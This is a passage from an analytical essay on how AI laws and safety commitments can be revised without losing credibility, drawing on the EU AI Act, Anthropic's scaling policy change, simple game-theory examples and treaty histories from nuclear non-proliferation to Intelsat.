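A provisional title does not limit how long a regulation stays in force. China's Interim Measures for generative AI have no expiry date. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expected a comprehensive AI law, first circulated as a draft in March 2024, to replace them, but they are still in force.

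Frazier notes that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure how far to adapt to a law that may soon disappear. He also proposes sunrise clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until the regulator shows it can enforce the law. California's privacy agency fell behind its deadlines for writing rules, so a court delayed enforcement. A sunrise clause could have required the agency to have a minimum number of technical staff before the duties began. The European Commission similarly proposed, without success, delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties until technical standards were available.

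### What do compulsory reviews achieve?

A review clause avoids accidental lapses but may achieve nothing. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and made very few changes. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, completed by 2014, found that the agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Frazier infers from this that many statutes need correction too. But the 90% figure may partly reflect which rules agencies chose to review, and clarifying a sentence is a much smaller change than repealing a rule. Still, the difference between the two findings suggests that an agency's willingness to act on a review matters at least as much as the duty to conduct one.

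California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and to recommend whether to update them, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider scientific developments and whether a company can tell before training a model that the law will apply. From the same date, another state office must publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, which could provide evidence for later reviews.

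The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions, but the legislature would have to pass a new law to adopt them. The review could still give legislators an agreed proposal and make inaction more embarrassing. But if the legislature ignored a recommendation to change the compute threshold, the old threshold would remain.

Most early AI rules do not specify what evidence should lead to a change. Kolt and colleagues compared the EU's AI Act, China's Interim Measures, Biden's executive order and the voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All four could be adapted in some way, but none specified what information would be enough to trigger a change. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency are likely to miss something.

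### How adaptable are the EU's digital laws?

Schrepel has made the most systematic attempt to compare such provisions. He examined eight EU laws on the digital economy adopted between 2022 and 2024. They are the AI Act, the Digital Services Act on online platforms, the Digital Markets Act on the power of the largest technology companies, the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of connected products, the Chips Act on semiconductors, and three others on data sharing and the computer systems of financial firms.

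He assessed each law against 14 criteria in four groups:

- **Monitoring:** whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether they receive it in real time, and whether computers can process it.
- **Triggers:** whether the law defines indicators for when to revise it, sets a timetable for reviews, and makes them compulsory.
- **Means of change:** whether a change needs new legislation, where the Commission can act alone, how much of the law can change, and whether it can become both stricter and more lenient.
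- **Learning:** whether a dedicated body proposes changes, who can start a revision, and whether consultation and an impact assessment are required.

The laws did best on timetables. Nearly all require reviews, usually every three to five years, although the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, a shorter account of the results, Schrepel (2025) reports that about 75% of the laws require some collection of data about their effects. Only the Digital Services Act requires anything close to real-time monitoring, and only for very large platforms and search engines. Six of the eight laws use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission decide whether a review should lead to change.

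Only the Commission can start a revision under any of the eight laws. National governments and expert bodies can advise it, but they cannot make it act. Schrepel considers this a single point of failure, since an overworked or unwilling Commission can stop the whole process.

The AI Act did better than most of the others. Its AI Board, which represents the member states, can recommend amendments, and the AI Office must develop a method for assessing which systems belong on the high-risk and prohibited lists. The Commission can also change technical annexes through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can veto. But the definition of an "AI system" can change only through new legislation.

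The Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act have an unusual sunset clause. They last five years from August 2024, then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal avoids an accidental lapse, but it returns the burden of winning a vote to those who want the powers to end.

### What Article 112 requires

The European Commission's *Article 112* page sets out the timetable for reviewing the AI Act. The Commission must assess the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year while its delegated powers last. By August 2028 it must evaluate, among other things, whether to add new areas of high-risk use and whether the AI Office has enough power. It must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

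Schrepel's shorter account states that Article 112 says the Commission "may" propose revisions in response to new technology, and treats this wording as decisive. The Act says that the Commission "shall, if necessary" submit proposals. That is a duty, but the Commission decides when a proposal is necessary, so his practical concern mostly still holds. The account also says that the Commission can add high-risk uses to the Act's list but cannot remove them. In fact, Article 7 lets it remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not reduce overall protection.

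These mistakes show how hard it is to score a legal text, especially one this long. A more basic limitation is that some of the results reflect the EU's constitution rather than the drafting of a particular law. The EU's treaties give the Commission a near-monopoly on proposing legislation. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal but cannot compel one. Schrepel criticises the Chips Act and the Cyber Resilience Act for review clauses that do not empower the Commission to propose amendments, but the treaties already give it that power.

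The text of a law also cannot show whether officials will use the powers it gives them. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold, but the original number remained in place when the Act was revised in July 2026.

That revision, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came three years before the first review of the whole Act was due. The Commission proposed it because companies were complaining about costs and the technical standards were late. Political pressure therefore changed the law sooner than the review clause would have, which is reassuring for anyone who worries that the Act cannot change. But the high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone, so the revision could not draw on evidence of their effects.

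The Omnibus also shows that not everything depends on the Commission, which cannot fully control what the other institutions do with a law once it has opened it for revision. The Commission's original proposal did not ban "nudification" systems, but Parliament and the Council added that ban during negotiations. They also kept a duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, which the Commission had wanted to shift to public authorities, although the final text does not require any particular level of knowledge.

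### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with temporary relief from some rules. Sandboxes could provide evidence about a rule before everyone has to follow it, which scheduled reviews do not. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority launched the first in 2016 for financial technology, and the model has spread to more than 70 jurisdictions, according to Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*. The AI Act was the first EU law to require member states to set up sandboxes.

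Under the AI Act, a company and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system before it goes on the market. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not be fined for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for any harm it causes. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues report that companies still worry about penalties under other laws, such as those on medical devices, and have seen few successful examples.

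The Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year later than the original deadline. A country that starts its sandbox on that date will have only four months to learn from it before the first high-risk duties apply. The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox, with priority access for smaller companies.

Utah has already used a similar arrangement to inform legislation. Its AI office can agree to relax certain rules for a company for 12 months while the office studies the results. It began with mental health chatbots, and in 2025 legislators passed a law that restricts how these chatbots use people's data and advertise to them.

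Companies that volunteer for sandboxes are unlikely to be typical, however, because a company that expects to comply easily has more reason to invite a regulator in than one that cuts corners. Sandboxes are also better at revealing unnecessary paperwork than rare disasters. If a system causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses, the harm has about a 5% chance of occurring in a trial of 500 uses. Relaxing a rule after a trial without incident could therefore be a mistake.

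### Can companies rely on rules that keep changing?

Frequent revision seems to threaten legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know what the law requires of them. A company may spend six months training a model under one set of rules and find another in force when it finishes. Small firms may suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers to follow the changes.

Schrepel replies that outdated rules also create uncertainty, because companies must guess whether regulators will enforce them. He points out that the EU's Court of Justice requires that people be able to know their obligations precisely, but not that those obligations stay the same. In his view, legislators can preserve certainty by making the process of change predictable.

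He compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that adjust their timing when sensors detect waiting cyclists. Drivers cope well, and many do not realise the lights adapt. But only the length of a red light changes, and its meaning stays the same. A company needs to know what its duties are and when they might change. A notice period would help, and so would letting companies finish a project under the rules that applied when they started it.

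Schrepel's first remedy is to combine **stable principles with adjustable details**. Legislators would state which parts of a law are essential, such as its core definitions and protections for fundamental rights, and only legislators could change those parts. Regulators could update technical standards and procedures much faster. But a technical detail can determine whom the law protects. Changing a compute threshold, for example, can exempt most of an industry. Core definitions can also become outdated, as happened when general-purpose models did not fit the AI Act's original categories.

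Fixed triggers would start a review automatically when, for example, harmful incidents or the cost of compliance passed a set level. Schrepel would combine these with scheduled reviews, perhaps every year for technical annexes, every three years for operating rules and every five for the core of the law. Regulators would have to propose a change or explain why none was needed. An emergency trigger would cover sudden developments.

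Numerical triggers also have weaknesses. If 50 reported incidents would start a review, companies that feared stricter rules might report fewer. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, but warns that companies may circumvent rules. Indicators can also miss some of a rule's effects. Schrepel notes that regulators cannot observe products that a rule stopped anyone from developing. They also can't directly observe accidents that the rule prevented. Using a number to start the review, but letting reviewers consider other evidence, would partly address Kolt and colleagues' concern about overly detailed rules.

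**Letting several bodies start a review** would reduce dependence on the Commission. Schrepel suggests allowing member states that together have at least 35% of the EU's population to petition for one. This would favour large countries. On recent population figures, Germany and France would need only one partner the size of Austria, while the 22 smallest members together would fall just short. Allowing a minimum number of governments to petition, whatever their countries' populations, would give smaller countries a realistic way to report problems.

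A review started in any of these ways could still end in a report that nobody acts on. Legislators could deal with this by applying a sunset clause to one detail instead of a whole law. If a review found a technical figure out of date, for instance, the figure recommended by a scientific panel could replace it after a year unless elected representatives rejected the change. The rest of the law would stay in force, so a missed deadline would not leave anyone unprotected. But the panel would gain real power, giving companies a strong reason to influence who sat on it.

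## Can a commitment be credible if it can be revised?

A company or government that can easily correct a rule can also easily abandon it, so others may be less willing to rely on the rule. The invented example that valued a revisable rule at 96 and a locked one at 68 did not account for this problem.

### Why others may not believe a sincere promise

Even if a promise is the best one to make today, breaking it may be the best choice later. Economists call this time inconsistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the classic account of it.

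"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants no houses on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not build dams there, and if people believed this, nobody would move in. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is the best policy. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. After someone has invented something, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but if the government always allowed this, people would invent less.

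The government in these examples is neither short-sighted nor badly informed. Kydland and Prescott explain that the problem arises because future policymakers have no reason to consider how expectations about their decisions affected what people did earlier. It arises even if people can predict policy only partly accurately.

AI rules could easily lose credibility if companies expect them to be postponed. Suppose a government announces that from next year it will block any model that has not passed an outside audit. If no company is ready by then, the government would postpone the rule, because blocking every model would do too much harm. Companies that expect this will not prepare, which makes a postponement more likely. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly for other reasons, but companies now have more reason to expect another delay.

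### Two developers that agree to slow down

Suppose two AI developers are considering a joint slowdown. Each year, each developer gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Each developer would like to promise to slow down, because the promise may persuade the other to slow down too. But once the other has slowed down, a developer gets 4 by racing instead of 3 by slowing down. If the agreement covered only one year, both would race. Two states would face the same temptation, and no court above them could enforce the deal.

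A longer agreement can solve this problem if cheating ends it for good. A developer that cheats then loses 2 in every later year, the difference between the payoffs from slowing down together and from racing. Suppose each developer values next year's payoff at 60% of this year's, the year after at 36%, and so on. All future years together are worth 1.5 times the present one, so a developer that cheats gains 1 but loses future cooperation worth 3, and the agreement holds.

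Now suppose one developer discovers a new training method that makes racing alone worth 9 to it this year. It gains 6 by cheating and still loses only 3, so it cheats and the agreement collapses, even if its original promise was sincere.

### When is the locked rule better?

The locked rule would be better if the power to revise weakened compliance so much that the revisable rule lost more than 28 of its 96 points, or about 29%.

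This break-even point depends heavily on how likely the rule is to be a misfit:

| Chance of a misfit | Value of locked rule | Value of revisable rule | Loss that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96 | 99.5 | 3.5% |
| 40% | 68 | 96 | 29% |
| 60% | 52 | 94 | 45% |

If lawmakers are almost certain that a rule is right, even a small loss of compliance is a good reason to lock it. A rule that is more likely wrong than right can lose nearly half its value and still be worth keeping open to revision. Locking becomes better at a smaller loss if lawmakers are bad at noticing mistakes. If a rule has a 40% chance of being a misfit, and lawmakers would notice the misfit only half the time, a loss of 17% is enough to make the locked rule better.

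These figures make the locked rule look better than it is because they assume everyone obeys it. A party that cannot change a rule may break it instead, as the developer with the new training method did.

### Escape clauses that cost something to use

An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies when such clauses help, using a mathematical model in which two countries have agreed to keep trade barriers low but the political pressure to protect local firms rises and falls unpredictably. Without an escape clause, a large enough surge in that pressure ends the agreement. With one, the government under pressure can raise its barriers for a time, accept a penalty, and then return with its reputation intact.

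The penalty has to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose the two AI developers agree on an escape fee of 2. In an ordinary year, cheating gains only 1, so neither uses the clause. The developer with the new method gains 6 by racing and pays 2, which leaves it with 4. Breaking the agreement outright would leave it with only 3, because it would lose future cooperation, so it pays the fee and stays. With a fee of 0.5, both developers would escape every year and the agreement would achieve nothing. With a fee of 4, the developer would rather break the agreement. (These sums ignore the effect of later escapes on what the agreement is worth.)

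In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country pays because others will otherwise treat it as a cheat. Nobody needs to force it to pay, so an international body only has to check the payment and tell the other members.

Escape clauses also change the comparison between locked and revisable rules. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shock makes the locked agreement worthless. Its expected value falls from 68 to 54.4, and the revisable agreement could then lose 43% of its value before becoming the worse choice.

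Flexibility can also make an agreement easier to sign. The political scientist James Fearon argued that governments bargain harder, and take longer to agree, when they expect a deal to last, because they will have to live with its terms. Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause lowers these stakes. They cite other scholars who think many countries would not have signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, without its safeguards.

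GATT's history gives some support to the claim about cost. Governments that used its main escape clause had to compensate the exporters they harmed or accept retaliation, and they used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the cheaper anti-dumping clause, which allows duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. In the 1990s, governments made the main clause cheaper by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use. The comparison is imperfect because the two clauses address different complaints and require different proof.

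Escape clauses are harder to apply to limits on AI. A government can remove a trade barrier after three years, but a developer that trains a more capable model while a limit is suspended for a year still has the model when the year ends. Escape clauses therefore suit deadlines and reporting duties better than limits meant to stop developers from building a dangerous model. Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties mostly lack such clauses. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer domestic surprises in that field, but the difficulty of undoing a temporary breach may be another reason.

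### Agreements that end on purpose

Another way to handle uncertainty is to let an agreement expire and negotiate a new one. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that under common conditions an end date makes a promise more credible. Julian Nyarko had found that US treaties stay in force longer than less formal international agreements, called executive agreements, and inferred that treaties are the stronger commitment. Koremenos replied that many of the shorter agreements had ended because their parties planned for them to end.

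One of Koremenos's examples is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while many African countries were growing more coffee and wanted flexible quotas. She thinks the dispute would have been intractable without an end date. Because the agreement had one, every country had an interest in complying until the next negotiation. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

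An agreement to slow down AI would raise a similar dispute. The leading country would want limits that preserved its lead, and a country that was catching up would be unlikely to accept them forever.

To test the theory more broadly, Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Separate sets of coders judged the problems each agreement faced and recorded its terms, so that neither judgement would influence the other. About 60% of the agreements faced high uncertainty about future conditions, and as her theory predicted, these were more likely to have an end date. Her earlier work, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), also linked end dates to how risk-averse governments are and how burdensome a limited term is for them.

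End dates are common in international agreements. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos reports that just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones last for a limited time. The average agreement lets its members withdraw but has no escape clause. Rosendorff and Milner had expected governments to use end dates and renegotiation less than escape clauses, because renegotiation is more burdensome. Their expectation may be right for trade agreements but not for treaties in general.

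This evidence shows how governments design treaties. It is weaker evidence that end dates make governments comply, since a government might choose a short term because it does not want to be bound for long. Koremenos answers that governments may make a promise permanent because it requires little of them. She thinks the coffee agreements required a larger change in American behaviour than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date.

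An end date can also weaken a commitment in its final year. The two developers in the example would then have no future cooperation to lose, so both would race unless they expected to renew the agreement.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test of these ideas because the company made a demanding promise and later withdrew it. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

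Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic also said that governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found the highest level of security against model theft was "currently not possible".

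The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Williams and Freund report another of the company's arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. Crossing a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. A promise that is too burdensome to keep can therefore distort the evidence that is supposed to activate it.

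Earlier versions of the policy contained an escape clause in a footnote. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it would have had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The company avoided this obligation, though it was a vague one, by rewriting the policy instead of using the clause.

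Williams and Freund still think the rewrite was better than keeping the promise and then invoking the clause, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its models added. They reacted negatively at first and became more positive after studying the new reports and goals. But they acknowledge that the old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding any transparency.

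Other critics think Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on his post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and argued that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the commitment at any time. Another said people had chosen jobs partly because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what.

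This case is a good example of time inconsistency. Anthropic's promise was useful in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. By 2026 Anthropic believed that keeping it could mean falling behind less careful rivals. Its reasons did not include advanced models proving less dangerous than it had feared. Even so, if a pause by one company would achieve little, the old rule was a poor fit and Anthropic was right to correct it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change was a correction or a retreat, because Anthropic both benefited from it and judged whether it was justified.

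The damage may extend beyond Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. If that view spreads, the next company that promises to slow down will have more trouble persuading its rivals to do the same.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the opposite weakness, since it is so loosely worded that a company would rarely need to revise it. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of protection that each company should have: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the others.

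In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the Accord's wording. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord says that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers, and the official argued that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever prove such a statement false. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

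The text is slightly firmer than this criticism suggests. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a passage saying that the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The Accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both claim to comply after very different audits.

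Some follow-up has begun. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Officials have also met the signatories. The deadlines that CNA reported for appointing auditors and setting minimum standards matter more for credibility, because anyone can check whether a company has met them. They would matter even more if the companies published their auditors' findings.

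### Who may revise a commitment, and on what grounds?

A party that would gain from loosening a rule should not be able to loosen it alone. Anthropic's new policy takes a small step towards this. If the company decides to proceed partly because a model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must approve the risk report. But the policy requires an outside reviewer only for extremely capable models, and only if the company has removed a significant amount from the report.

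Two developers or states could instead require each other's consent to revise a commitment. That would prevent either from leaving when it suited them, but would also let each block a correction that helped the other. An independent panel could avoid this deadlock if its proposals took effect unless both parties rejected them. This would work only if neither party could pressure the panel's members.

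Parties should revise a rule based on evidence about whether it works. If researchers find that a threshold no longer tracks danger, the parties should change the threshold. If a party finds that compliance has become expensive, it should have to pay to use an escape clause. Without this distinction, anyone who wants to avoid the cost can present the change as a lesson learned. Anthropic's experience suggests the parties should also decide in advance what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. The company says it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases, and an agreement could make that the default until an outside evaluator decided otherwise.

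Notice of withdrawal gives the other party time to protect itself. *Contracting on Time* (2005), a theoretical paper on business contracts, finds that parties can encourage efficient investment by repeatedly renegotiating fixed-term contracts, or by signing a permanent contract that either party may end after giving notice. Suppose a developer needs four months to secure the computing power for a large training run. If its rival can leave a slowdown agreement with one month's notice, the rival may get a three-month head start. Four months' notice would remove that advantage if inspectors could detect secret preparations. States would need to rely more on such inspections than businesses do, because businesses can take a broken contract to court.

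Loosening a rule should usually be harder than tightening it when a mistake could be irreversible. The temptation to break a safety promise is also a temptation to loosen the rule, so making both changes equally hard would not guard equally against both kinds of error. But a rule that is easy to tighten and hard to loosen will accumulate mistakes. If officials have a 5% chance each year of making the rule too strict, and nobody can reverse this, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten years is about 40%. Companies that expected this would have good reason to resist even a modest rule at the start.

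A compromise is to let officials tighten a rule quickly, but have the change lapse after six months unless the panel confirms it. Loosening a rule would need evidence and a longer notice period, but no party would have a permanent veto. For rules about what AI models may say, tightening should be the change that needs evidence and longer notice, because an overly strict rule can suppress the criticism that would reveal the mistake.

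## How have earlier treaties coped with technological change?

Governments have tried fixed terms, reviews, easy amendments and planned renegotiation in treaties on nuclear weapons, whaling, chemical weapons, the ozone layer and satellites. Each treaty has a different procedure for changing its rules, and some have coped with new technology much better than others.

### Nuclear weapons: a date in the definition

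The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets some states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members from acquiring them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. That date had passed before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could join this group by rushing to test a bomb.

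A fixed date also prevents the treaty from recognising later events. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. It has stayed outside, as have Pakistan and Israel. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member that sits on the 35-seat board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. More than 30 governments can therefore each block a change.

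Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the members chose to extend it indefinitely. In return, the states without nuclear weapons obtained stronger reviews every five years, a promise to complete a treaty banning nuclear tests, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. Another 25-year term would have ended in 2020 and given the states without nuclear weapons a second chance to bargain.

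A permanent Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has an advantage. Countries gave up nuclear weapons partly because their neighbours did too, and an end date would have encouraged each of them to prepare for the day the others were no longer bound. Inspections have also improved without an amendment to the treaty. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq, a member, had run a secret weapons programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that choose to sign it.

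### Whaling: a review that changed nothing

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The rule required the Commission to assess the moratorium's effects on whale stocks by 1990 and to consider setting other limits, but the moratorium is still in force.

Scientists at the International Whaling Commission developed a procedure for calculating safe catches from estimates of whale numbers and records of past hunting. The Commission accepted it in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit. Members could not agree on how to inspect whaling ships, and many had come to oppose commercial whaling even where stocks could sustain it, an objection that better data could not resolve.

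Changing catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes cast, which favours the status quo. The moratorium on commercial whaling passed by 25 votes to 7, or 78%, and would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it. The same rule now makes the moratorium hard to lift. When Japan proposed in 2018 to allow some commercial whaling again, it needed 51 of the 68 votes cast and got 27.

Members can also opt out by objecting within a set period. Norway did so and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, while Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed that July. Opponents of whaling reasonably regard the moratorium as a success because it helped some badly depleted species recover. But the moratorium looked temporary and stayed in place because its review clause provided for no automatic change if members disagreed.

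### Chemical weapons: a general ban and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A new nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon even before it is added to the treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals that members must declare and inspectors must check.

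Members can change the lists without ratifying an amendment. If the treaty's executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If someone objects, a conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two groups of these chemicals to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which list the chemicals subject to its verification rules. Russia made a rival proposal. The treaty's member states adopted versions of both by consensus in November 2019. These were the first changes to the schedules, and they took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after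 the first proposal.

The procedure was fairly quick once governments decided to use it, but they had waited a long time. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, had exposed the programme in 1992 and published the agents' structures in 2008. The new entries were also incomplete. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, inspectors identified a related agent that was not on the updated list, although the general ban still covered it.

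This combination suggests how to write AI rules that depend on purpose. The treaty bans any toxic chemical that has no permitted purpose, whereas the first draft of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models. An AI rule could not copy the treaty exactly, because these models have many legitimate uses.

### The ozone layer: one treaty with a fast and a slow procedure

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 originally required industrial countries to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by 1999. Its members can use an "adjustment" to tighten the controls on substances the treaty already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. An adjustment normally binds every member six months after formal notice, including those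 that voted against it.

Members used this power almost immediately. In 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would end nearly all use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The treaty also requires expert panels to review the science, technology and costs at least every four years, so members had current evidence when they voted.

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons, the replacement gases that turned out to warm the climate, needed this slower route. Governments proposed controls in 2009, agreed on them in Kigali in 2016, and brought them into force in 2019. The United States did not ratify the Kigali Amendment until 2022.

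The contrast between these two procedures is better evidence than most comparisons between treaties, because the organisation and most of its members were the same. It is still imperfect, because hydrofluorocarbons barely affect the ozone layer and governments therefore had to agree to extend the treaty to a different problem.

Two other features made adjustments easier. Members had agreed on a measure of harm, ozone-depleting potential, which compares each substance with the gas CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as 1, a tonne of the fire-fighting gas halon 1301 as 10, and a tonne of the refrigerant HCFC-22 as 0.055. Companies also found affordable substitutes. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced it would stop making CFCs, and from 1990 a fund that industrial countries paid for helped developing countries to switch.

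### Intelsat: an agreement designed to be replaced

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in August 1964 under an interim agreement. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the text and each founder's share of the votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Later members could receive at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room. The American share could therefore fall only to:

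61 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives these figures as 60.1% and 50.5%, but the founders' shares add up to 100% only if the American share is 61%.

The United States had a guaranteed majority, so it could block any decision, but it could not make every decision alone. On 14 matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, an additional 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5% at the start, so the Europeans could delay an American plan but not necessarily stop it.

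The agreement also set a timetable for its own replacement. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. Members were to aim for new terms by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement would remain in force until a permanent one replaced it, so the United States would keep its majority if the talks failed.

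Talks began on time in February 1969 and lasted 27 months. They moved forward in 1970, when Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. According to the American Presidency Project, 73 of the 79 member states approved the new terms in the final vote and none opposed them. The terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), limited each governor on the board to 40% of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. The United States could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

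The United States also lost day-to-day control. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system, would hand management to Intelsat's own staff by 1979. Members gained a procedure for launching the separate regional satellites that the United States had wanted to prevent.

### Why did the United States accept the loss?

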